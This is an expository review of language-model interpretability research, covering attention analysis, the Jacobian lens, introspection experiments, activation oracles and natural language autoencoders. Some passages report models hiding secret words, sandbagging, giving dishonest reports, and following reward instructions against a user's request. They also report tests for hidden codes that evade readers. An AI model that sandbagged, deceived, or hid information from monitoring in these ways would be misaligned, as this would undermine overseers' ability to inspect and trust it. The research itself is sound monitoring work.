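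In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) try to simplify the sum by dividing the space shared by queries and keys into a few interpretable parts. The attention score is high when features in a query and a key line up within one of these parts.

A head's role on one prompt may be only part of what it does. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool for examining a head's behaviour across a wide range of text. They used it on a Haiku head that earlier work had linked to choosing answers in multiple-choice questions. None of the head's strongest examples involved multiple choice. The head seemed to pick out relevant content of many kinds, including the right label for a text's sentiment.

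Another head, known for measuring line length, also joined the pieces of long words and years. The model splits 1776 into "1" and "776", for example, and this head attends from the second piece to the first. The feature pairs on individual examples suggested that it did this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tested each year, it attended strongly only up to 1986.

Luger and colleagues tested a third head on 185 specially written sentences, each listing five cities as belonging to one country when one of them was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the others. Yet many of the head's examples in ordinary text didn't clearly fit this pattern. Researchers still have no method that divides an attention layer into simple units, as a transcoder imperfectly does for an MLP.

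### Does one graph amount to a mechanism?

A graph that passes its intervention tests can give a causal explanation of one answer. The claim that it shows a mechanism is broader, because it means that the same parts do the same job across some range of inputs. The Dallas and addition results support this kind of claim because researchers looked beyond the original prompt. In the Dallas case they predicted what would happen with another state, and in the addition case they found the same feature at work in a citation. The head that handles years shows how easily such a claim can be too broad.

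Features that are too specific make recurring mechanisms harder to recognise. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during" and looked for a "say 'during'" feature active on all of them, but each candidate was active on only some. Two graphs can therefore look different even when the model is doing much the same thing.

In principle, researchers could read the connections between features directly from the model's weights instead of working prompt by prompt. But overlapping directions create connections that serve no purpose. In the earlier toy model with French, law and cookery in two dimensions, the French direction has a projection of −0.5 onto the law direction, so any feature that writes "French" will slightly suppress any feature that reads "law". Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, write that avoiding such interference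 was their main reason for studying attribution graphs.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) showed the problem in a trained one-layer transformer. When the model reaches "ACETYLCHOLIN", it correctly predicts a final "E". But the largest direct connection from the token "IN" to any output is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other parts of the model outweigh this connection. Ranking the connections by size would therefore put a harmful one first.

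Turner and colleagues measured how much each connection affected the model's predictions and whether removing it made them better or worse. Removing the least effective 70% raised the prediction loss by only about 0.01. But writing out every connection had turned the model's 2.9 million weights into about 331 million, and tens of millions of these appeared helpful. They conclude that removing interference won't be enough to make even this tiny model readable, and that researchers will probably need to describe it using different units.

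## Can activations be read as words the model has not said?

Turning an activation directly into a list of words is much quicker than building and labelling an attribution graph. Every language model does this with its final activation when it scores the tokens in its vocabulary, and researchers can apply the same step to earlier layers.

### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, treats a middle-layer activation *h* as if it were the final one:

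logit lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*h*))

Here norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its final readout, and *W* is the matrix that turns the result into token scores. The logit lens works well in the last layers but often fails earlier. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model hasn't yet rotated its earlier activations into the coordinates that the output uses. Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the final readout scores "spider" from the first. If a middle layer stores "spider" in the second number and later layers move it to the first, the logit lens gives the middle-layer activation (0, 2) a "spider" score of zero.

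In July 2026, Anthropic published a correction called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which its researchers later used to label neurons. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the effect of a small change. If a researcher adds a small vector *δ* to the activation *h* at token *t*, the final activation *y* at the same or a later token *t*′ changes by roughly

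change in *y*ₜ′ ≈ (∂*y*ₜ′ / ∂*h*ₜ) × *δ*

The term in brackets is the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. Each entry measures how strongly one number in the final activation responds to a small change in one number in the earlier activation. In the toy model, the Jacobian moves the second number into the first place. It turns (0, 2) into (2, 0), so "spider" gets a score of 2.

A Jacobian from a single prompt also reflects what the model is doing with a concept on that prompt. Suppose that adding "France" raises the score of the word "France" by 1 on each of ten prompts. One of the prompts asks for a capital, and there it also raises "Paris" by 3. On that prompt "Paris" comes out ahead, but the averages over all ten are 1 for "France" and 0.3 for "Paris". Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged the Jacobians over 1,000 prompts:

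*J* = average of ∂*y*ₜ′ / ∂*h*ₜ over prompts, tokens *t* and tokens *t*′ ≥ *t*

J-lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*))

The output is a ranked list of tokens that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, on average across many contexts. Researchers need to compute a separate *J* for each layer, but only once.

An older correction, the tuned lens, uses a map for each layer, trained to match the model's final prediction. It tends to skip the intermediate steps. On one prompt with the answer "red", the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the tuned lens gave "red" throughout. Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts. The J-lens did best on all six, but it was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token.

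### Swapping a spider for an ant

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. In the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens gave "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

That shows only that the concept is decodable. To test whether the model used it, the researchers swapped it for another. Each token has a J-lens vector, which is its row of the matrix *WJ*. They wrote the activation as

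*h* = *c*₁ × spider + *c*₂ × ant + remainder

and exchanged *c*₁ and *c*₂. If the coordinates were 3 and 0.5, they became 0.5 and 3, and the remainder stayed the same. With this swap at every token, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

The researchers repeated the test on 50 two-step questions, each time picking a random replacement of the same kind. The model's answer changed to match the replacement in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This agrees with Anthropic's attribution graphs, which used a quite different method and showed a two-step route from Dallas to Austin.

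In Sonnet 4.5, swapping intermediate concepts such as "spider" worked in earlier layers than swapping answers such as "8", by a median of about 17%. This suggests that the model used the intermediate concept before it had computed the answer. If the "spider" swap changed the answer directly, because the "spider" vector contained a bit of "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

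Other examples are harder to explain as word association. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens ranked 21 first, 42 some layers later, and 49 only near the end. In a couplet, Sonnet 4.5 planned to end a line with "fight" and wrote "the coming fight". After the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", it wrote "morning light", so the planned rhyme also affected the word before it.

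### The J-space and five properties of a workspace

There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions, so weighted sums of them can produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of weighted sums that use only a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, and only positive weights. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest vector in this set, and it never accounted for more than 10% of the variance.

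The name "workspace" comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to the theory, many specialised brain processes run in parallel outside awareness, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared space of limited capacity that many of these processes can read. The researchers took five functional properties from the theory: verbal report, directed modulation (deliberate control over what is in the workspace), internal reasoning, flexible generalisation and selectivity.

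For verbal report, they asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The J-lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer, and swapping in "Rugby" made the model say "Rugby". Some link to speech was inevitable, since the J-lens is built from effects on output. The researchers therefore also tested whether a concept's J-space part matters more than the rest of its representation. They made a vector for each concept by averaging activations, without using the J-lens, and split it in two. They did the same for internal reasoning, with two-step questions like the one about the spider:

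| | Verbal report | Internal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the vector's variance in the J-space | 6–7% | 10–15% |
| Success when swapping J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Success when swapping only the J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Success when swapping only the rest | 5% | 28% |
| The same, with the concept's J-space content held fixed | 0% | 6% |

A change succeeded in the report test if the new item entered the model's top five answers, and in the reasoning test if the new answer came first. In the report test, the researchers scaled all the changes to the same size. A part with 6.5% of the variance has only about a quarter of the whole vector's length (√0.065 ≈ 0.25), so the 59% overstates its effect at its natural size. The last row is stronger evidence because it shows that the rest of the vector does very little unless its effect passes through the J-space.

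The test of directed modulation changed the instructions without editing the activations. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". The J-lens gave "orange" at "crookedly". When the model had to work out 3² − 2 instead, the J-lens gave "nine" and then "seven". The target concept almost never appeared without such instructions. But just mentioning the concept worked nearly as well as an instruction to focus on it, so priming could explain much of the effect. Telling the model a concept was irrelevant made it appear less often than a bare mention did, which is better evidence of control.

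Flexible generalisation means that many operations can use the same representation. The researchers applied the same swap, replacing the model's representation of "France" with that of "China", in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the right answer for China each time. Across 16 operations on countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and in 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and worst for number words. They failed most often when the original concept had been only weakly present in the J-lens, so the model may have stored those concepts in some other form.

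Selectivity is the claim that routine processing bypasses the workspace. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages and, in the model's activations, replaced the name of each passage's language with another, such as "Spanish" with "French". When asked to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it, the model nearly always answered according to the new language. When asked to continue a Spanish passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in every task, even where replacing it had no effect. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), which applies the J-lens to the open model Olmo-3-7B, warns that J-lens readouts don't show that a model uses the information.

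A second test used the length of a line of text. Sonnet 4.5 can break lines at a consistent width. While it did so, no count appeared in the J-lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the break. When the researchers asked for the length of one line, the count did appear, and the same swap changed the model's answer from 46 to 65.

The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each token over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Performance on translation, summarising and writing sonnets fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5, while performance on classifying sentiment and answering multiple-choice questions barely fell. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its working.

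The J-space also has some of the structure expected from the theory. It held coherent content only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were in the J-space at a time. MLPs amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, and certain attention heads passed them between tokens. After the researchers removed the top 1% of those heads, the model could report a concept they had inserted only 9% of the time, down from 54%. Removing random heads did not reduce this rate.

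### Access is not experience

Philosophers distinguish access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning, speech and action, from phenomenal consciousness, which is subjective experience. The five properties concern access consciousness. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on how the two are related, so their results could all be correct even if Claude has no subjective experience.

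When the researchers removed J-space content, Claude's language became detached and mechanical, both when it described its own stream of consciousness and when it described another person opening a letter or waiting for bad news. The J-space therefore seems to support writing about experience in general. A novelist's notes also do this without having any experiences, so the result doesn't show that Claude has them.

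In another experiment, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about a concept while copying a sentence. The concept appeared in the J-lens anyway, and so did words beginning with "fail" (in 93% of trials) and "damn" (82%). In the base model, before training as an assistant, the figures were 17% and 30%. The researchers tentatively call this a trace of the model monitoring itself, but they didn't show that failing to suppress the concept caused those words to appear. The instruction itself could have caused them.

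*J-Space*, an explainer on the Hugging Face site, concludes that the paper does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences. That seems right. For someone who thinks the functional properties are sufficient for consciousness, the findings are evidence that Claude is conscious, but that argument depends mostly on the premise.

### Reviews and replications

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reviewed the work at Anthropic's request in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026). Nanda finds the evidence for stored intermediate steps strong, particularly the arithmetic and the poem, and says the finding matters whether or not it resembles a global workspace. The work barely changed Nanda's views on consciousness.

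Nanda considers another explanation for the results on two-step questions. A prompt about the country that makes champagne might activate a general "French" direction, which the model adds to a "capital city" direction to get "Paris". "France" would then not be a real intermediate step, and swapping it should work about as well as swapping "Paris". The timing results from Claude are evidence against this. But when Nanda's group repeated the test on the open model Qwen3.6-27B, the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts, so the explanation may hold in some cases.

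The group reproduced several of the main findings on Qwen, using only 25 prompts to compute the average Jacobian. That may be enough, because in Anthropic's own tests the J-lens beat the other lenses with as few as ten. Nanda recommends the J-lens for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour but is less confident in using it to confirm them, because nobody has properly measured its false positive rate.

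*JLence* is an independent implementation of the lens for smaller models. It runs on a single Mac and covers four Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The derivatives it computes agree to within 1–2% with direct measurements of how the output responds to a small change.

In an amateur researcher's test on GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers of the 124-million-parameter version and at 22 of 23 layers of the 355-million-parameter version. For these comparisons, the researcher scored each lens by how highly it ranked the model's own next token, which the J-lens also predicts poorly in Claude. This part of the test is therefore weak evidence about whether the J-lens finds unspoken concepts.

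But the J-lens also did worse at predicting the tokens one to five places further on, which is harder to dismiss because its average includes effects on later tokens. In the larger model, the gap was wider for more distant tokens. More data and different settings didn't reverse the result. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and the test didn't include questions with a known intermediate step, so the result doesn't refute the findings on Claude. Still, anyone using the J-lens on a new model should first check that it finds concepts known to be there.

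### Concepts longer than one token

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can't show the full name of a concept that takes several tokens. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, gave Llama-3.1-8B a prompt whose answer was "event horizon". The unspoken intermediate concept was "black hole", but the J-lens showed only "black", which could also begin "black coffee".

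Concept Lens uses such fragments and the prompt to generate candidate phrases. It then runs each phrase through the model and compares the resulting activations with the original one. On 2,400 prompts for each of five open models, it put the right concept in its top ten 36.6% of the time. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates, this rose to at least 80% on every model, so most of the failures occurred because the right phrase was not among the candidates. Because the prompt helps to generate the candidates, a plausible phrase could come from the text alone, and the comparison with the activation has to rule that out.

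Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each of about 12,700 common words, including words of several tokens, by averaging activations from just before the model would say the word. Swapping the vector for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the nationality Claude gave for the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German, but swapping the vectors for only the first token of each name did not change it. However, reading activations with these averaged vectors sometimes gives the model's eventual answer instead of an intermediate step, as the tuned lens does.

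The words the lens can show also depend on how a model splits text into tokens. Qwen has single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases. In preliminary work, Nanda's group found tokens meaning "what does it mean" in the J-lens after ambiguous lines of poetry, and suppressing them seemed to make the model worse at resolving the ambiguity. An English-based vocabulary might have no single token for the same step.

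Longer phrases would still leave out how concepts relate. A reader can't tell from a list containing "fraud", "user" and "report" whether the user committed the fraud or reported it.

### Does this need a workspace?

Under any theory, a model that answers a two-step question in a single pass has to keep the result of the first step somewhere. Nanda argues that it would be efficient to keep it in a consistent form. Many parts of the model may need to use "basketball" after the name "Michael Jordan", and with a shared direction they don't each have to learn a separate format. Since some of those parts help produce the word as output, the shared direction would tend to affect the word's score, and the J-lens could find it. This would explain the spider and arithmetic results, and at least part of the France–China result, without reference to the brain.

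Some of the workspace-like structure may come from the lens itself. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the strength with which a direction survives the averaging is a product of three quantities:

strength = average size of effect × consistency over later tokens × consistency across contexts

The consistencies range from 0 to 1. A direction that raises a score by 4 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 4 in the other half has a large effect but zero consistency across contexts, so the J-lens misses it. The J-lens therefore favours lasting, general-purpose concepts such as the citrus fruits. None of the three quantities depends on how much variance a direction explains, so the J-space's small share of variance doesn't show that a model has a small workspace.

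Ostrow and colleagues confirmed these preferences only in toy models, and they leave open whether a workspace exists. The formula also can't explain why swapping "Spanish" changes which author the model names but not the language it continues in. This selectivity fits workspace theory better than the other results do, but it also has a simpler possible explanation. A model may store a language's name separately from the patterns it uses to write in that language, and the J-lens finds the name because it is designed to detect words.

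To support the theory over that account, researchers would need to predict which tasks depend on the J-space, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to do this. For example, with J-space content removed, the model could still pick the odd one out but could not complete analogies. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that "automatic" processing in a language model could be defined as processing that doesn't depend on the J-space. The claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would then be true by definition.

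They did use training to test one prediction. If a model reasons with representations of what it might say, teaching it what to say when interrupted should also change how it acts without interruptions. They trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when interrupted partway through a task. In separate tests without interruptions, its average dishonesty score in reports on fabricated software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the J-lens vectors for 176 related words raised the score to 0.22. This is good evidence that the training had its effect through these vectors, though Nanda points out that several other theories of how language models work could have motivated the same experiment.

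The comparison with the brain was also partly developed during the research. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, exchanged several rounds of comments with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey while Anthropic was still revising its report, partly in response to their questions (*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, 2026). That probably improved the experiments, but it makes the match with the theory less impressive than if the predictions had been fixed beforehand. The match is also incomplete. Anthropic found no clearly separate specialist modules, and a single pass through a transformer lacks the recurrent loops that the theory treats as central to how the brain sustains and broadcasts information.

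## Can a language model describe activations in plain sentences?

Sentences can show how concepts relate, which a list of words can't. Language models already write sentences, so the simplest approach is to ask a model to describe its own activations.

### Asking a model about itself

A model's description of its own thoughts proves little by itself, because the model was trained on many descriptions of people's thoughts and can imitate them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, October 2025), Jack Lindsey put known concepts into Claude's activations and checked whether Claude reported them.

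Lindsey made a vector for "bread", for example, by giving the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", taking the activation just before the reply and subtracting the average activation for other words. In the test prompt, Lindsey explained that researchers might inject a thought and asked the model whether it detected one. Lindsey then added the vector to the residual stream while the model answered, as in steering.

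Steering a model towards "bread" can make it write about bread, and it could then infer the injection from its own words. A trial therefore counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept. With vectors for 50 random words, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials with no injection, no production model claimed to detect one, although the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%.

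Lindsey tested whether the vectors simply made Claude more likely to say yes. On unrelated questions that Claude normally answers with "no", the same vectors did not increase the number of "yes" answers. Random vectors had to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then Claude noticed only 9 out of 100. The explanation in the prompt also mattered. When Lindsey left it out and just asked, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", only 2 of 50 trials suggested introspection.

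In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into Claude's reply and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally called it an accident. If Lindsey also added the "bread" vector to the activations before that word, Claude was more likely to accept the word as intentional, and it made up a reason for having thought of bread. Claude's answer therefore depended on its earlier activations.

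Later work supports the finding that models can detect an injection, but casts doubt on how well they can identify the injected concept. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found moderate detection rates with no false positives, and they attribute the ability mostly to the training that turns a base model into an assistant. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on large open models. The models could often tell that something was wrong but could not reliably identify the concept, and they tended to guess common, concrete ones. A method that fails on four out of five strong, artificial signals is not much use for reading ordinary activations, so researchers train models for the task.

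### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations inserted into its input. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made one by fine-tuning a copy of the target model, the model whose activations they wanted to read. The oracle's prompt contains a layer number, some placeholder tokens and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Each placeholder stands for one activation *v* from the target model. Early in the oracle's own run, the researchers change its activation *h* at that placeholder:

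*h* → *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖

Suppose *h* is (3, 4), which has length 5, and *v* is (0, 20). The formula shrinks *v* to length 5, giving (0, 5), and adds it to *h* to get (3, 9). The oracle therefore receives the direction of the target's activation but not its length.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle on about a million examples of three tasks. In the first, it answered questions about the target model's instructions, such as what tone they required. In the second, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. In the third, it predicted up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations. The third task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples.

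They then tested the oracle on further-trained copies of the target model, although its training had included no activations from such copies. Some copies played a version of Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In a test where the target followed a secret instruction given in code, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%. Methods that used only the target's text still beat the oracle on one of the three kinds of secret.

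Oracles also give many false or vague answers. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), partly blame the training questions, because training rewards good guesses if the activations often don't contain the answer. They got more specific answers by training on a better set of conversations.

An oracle can also base a guess on the question itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one of the oracles they had trained about a model's reply to a request to bypass electronic locks, and the oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names. Rewording a question could raise or lower scores by about 10%.

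### Descriptions that can rebuild the activation

The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, needs no question. It consists of two further copies of the target model. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a written description. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The researchers judge the description by how close the rebuilt activation *ĥ* is to the original *h*:

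loss = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

They first rescale every activation to length 1. They also report the FVE, as is done for SAEs, but here the information has to pass through text instead of a list of feature strengths.

The researchers prompt the verbaliser to write four or five short passages describing a vector. They replace one token's vector in the prompt with the activation, multiplied by a constant. The reconstructor keeps only the target's layers up to the one the activation came from. It takes the description as input, and a learned linear map turns its activation at the last token into *ĥ*.

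Untrained copies can't do this. The verbaliser has never had a middle-layer activation in its input, so it writes nonsense. The researchers therefore train both copies on a simpler task first. They cut texts off at random points, record the activation at the last token and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" there to predict the next words. They then train the verbaliser to produce the summary from the activation and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This warm start gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

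The summaries are Claude's guesses, made without seeing the activation. The next stage doesn't need them. It uses reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they get a high reward. The verbaliser writes a description, and its reward is the negative of the squared error in the rebuilt activation. For the open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes those whose reward is above the group's average more likely.

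Suppose that in a toy model the first number stands for French and the second for law, and that a French contract has the activation (0.8, 0.6). The verbaliser writes two descriptions:

| Description | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "French text" | (1, 0) | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| "French legal text" | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.08 | −0.08 |

The average reward is −0.24, so training makes the second description more likely and the first less likely. In the same step, the reconstructor learns to rebuild the activation better from both descriptions. A penalty also keeps the verbaliser close to its warm-started version. By the end of training, the FVE was between 0.6 and 0.8.

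### Do better reconstructions mean better descriptions?

The reward does not require descriptions to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in five settings where they could tell in advance what an activation should contain. The tests included classifying the source text, picking its real continuation and identifying traits of the user, such as occupation. Others dealt with hints in a model's chain of thought and with sandbagging, meaning deliberately poor answers.

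Performance rose along with FVE on all three models, though some gains were small, such as the Opus NLA's rise from 83% to 86% on classification. The Opus NLA had the lowest FVE of the three but the best scores on four of the five tests, so FVE is not a good way to compare NLAs for different models. A language model that just read the source text would probably do well on all of these tests. They show that the descriptions became more informative, but not that the descriptions contained anything a reader couldn't have got from the text.

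The verbaliser and reconstructor might also develop a private code. For example, the order of the paragraphs could carry information that no human reader would notice. In early runs without the warm start, some descriptions became garbled while the FVE rose. To look for a subtler code, the researchers paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Each change should break a code while keeping the meaning, and each reduced the FVE only slightly. Removing contradictory claims or cutting the text to two or three sentences reduced the FVE much more, but those changes also remove ordinary information.

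The researchers also edited descriptions to try to change what the model did. For the couplet in which Opus 4.6 appeared to plan the rhyme "rabbit", they took the description of the activation at the line break before the second line and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference for steering:

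Δ = *ĥ*(edited) − *ĥ*(original)

*h* → *h* + *α*‖*h*‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time and sometimes produced strange results, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description didn't change the rhyme on Opus 4.6. It did on Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had found the planning.

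The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the steering might just have made that word more likely. A second edit avoids this problem. Opus had instructions that rewarded even numbers, and it gave even numbers to a user who asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a vector that made Opus give odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than that of a random vector.

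These results are better evidence that the reconstructor works than that the verbaliser does. If a person had written both versions of the description without looking at any activation, a good reconstructor could still have turned the difference into a useful steering vector. The experiments show that the rebuilt directions affect the model's behaviour, but each claim in a description still needs checking.

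### True themes and false details

NLA descriptions contain a lot of confabulation. When the open model Qwen2.5-7B processed a text that gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, the description gave "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". It correctly indicated that the text revealed a real name, and two of the invented surnames look a bit like the true one, but all three names were wrong.

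Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for patterns in these errors by having Claude Haiku 4.5 check the Opus NLA's claims against the source text. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about names, quotations or other details. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA named a well-known chronicle that fit the subject but wasn't in the text. The researchers also compared descriptions of the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims repeated across several of them were more likely to be true. Repetition is only modest evidence that a claim is true, because activations at neighbouring tokens are similar and the verbaliser could make the same mistake about all of them.

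Deleting a true claim also raised the reconstruction error more, on average, than deleting a false one. The rate of false claims still stayed roughly flat during training, though this difference should have pushed it down. The difference was too noisy on individual texts to identify single false claims.

The toy model shows one way that false details can survive. Suppose the verbaliser calls the French contract "a French will". If the reconstructor turns both phrases into (0.6, 0.8), they get the same reward. The false detail may even increase the reward if "will" makes the reconstructor represent law more strongly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the general point that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly.

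Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured the gap on one released NLA by comparing pairs of descriptions. The NLA's reconstructor rebuilt an activation from each description, and the description whose rebuilt activation was closer to the real one won. The original description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of different conversations. It won 60.2% of comparisons against a copy of itself with one claim made false, which is only about one and a half standard errors above chance (35 cases, standard error 6.7 percentage points). Denamganaï had to assume that the original descriptions were true, though they often get some details wrong. But a human reader would probably find the task harder without the real activation to compare against.

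Results on open models are less encouraging than Anthropic's. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. One language model used the descriptions to choose the real continuation of each text from ten options, and another checked every claim against the text that came before the activation:

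| Target model | Right continuation chosen (%) | Claims unsupported or contradicted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0 | 92.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6 | 83.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0 | 76.4 |

The descriptions are therefore very informative but mostly unsupported by the earlier text. Unsupported descriptions are not necessarily false. The warm start teaches the verbaliser to describe what is likely to come next, so a description of the model's prediction may be correct even if the earlier text doesn't support it.

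Lek and colleagues also trained three NLAs and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Anthropic found that the rate stayed flat on Claude. The two studies used different models and judges, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Neither result suggests that training for better reconstruction will remove confabulation.

Lek and colleagues propose changing the reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but the reconstructor's best single guess is still zero, the average of right and left, so the expected squared error is the same with or without the description. Their method, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and has it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, the reconstructor can use "horizontal"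 to choose right, and the description is rewarded.

On three open models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information, with less growth in confabulation and fewer badly written passages, but it still doesn't reward truth directly. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also questions reconstruction as a test of faithfulness. It judges descriptions claim by claim and compares the verbaliser's own reconstructor with an independent one that has not adapted to the verbaliser.

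### Reading the activation or guessing from the text

Even a true description might not reveal anything about the target model. Suppose the prompt mentions Japan and the verbaliser reports that the currency is the yen. The target may have represented "yen", or it may have represented only "Japan" and the verbaliser added the currency from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) set out to separate these possibilities in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*. They use "privileged information" to mean information that is accessible from a model's internals but not from its text.

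Li and colleagues first looked at six sets of factual questions that earlier researchers had used to test verbalisers. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a trained verbaliser, a forerunner of activation oracles, averaged 64%. The ordinary model also scored 64% when it read the prompt without access to activations. On a second model, reading the prompt gave 68% and the verbaliser 61%. Li and colleagues also trained a model to recover the prompt from the activations, and answering from the recovered prompt worked about as well as the verbaliser on most of the questions. High scores on these tests are therefore no evidence that a verbaliser has privileged information.

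Li and colleagues then taught a target model facts about invented people, which the verbaliser could learn only from the target's activations. When the facts matched the stereotypes associated with the names, the verbaliser got the person's country right 72% of the time. When they shuffled the facts among the people, this fell to 3%. With made-up names and made-up attributes, the verbaliser scored zero on every question. It had apparently been guessing the country from the name.

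They also did the reverse, training the verbaliser but not the target on invented facts. A faithful verbaliser would have had no way to get these facts from the target's activations, yet this one gave the invented favourite food 45% of the time. With at most ten possible answers per attribute, some of these matches will have been lucky guesses, but 45% is too high for luck alone.

The experiments leave open the possibility that verbalisers can sometimes read a target's knowledge. In a version of the test with fewer possible answers, a linear probe averaged only about 25%, so the facts may not have been easy to find in the activations. Karvonen and colleagues later built their own version of the shuffled test. Their oracles for open models named the right attribute about 14% of the time, up from about 5% without training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The Taboo result is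 also hard to explain as a reading of the prompt, which didn't contain the secret word. These results show that oracles can obtain some privileged information, although they miss most of it. When asked directly, the open target models could answer more than 80% of open-ended questions about the invented people.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reply that an NLA's verbaliser sees one activation, not the whole conversation, so it has less material from which to draw its own conclusions. A description of fewer than 500 tokens also can't reproduce the much longer texts used to train the verbaliser, and the verbaliser gets no leading question that might suggest an answer. They offer the first point as speculation and accept that a verbaliser could still infer things the activation doesn't contain.

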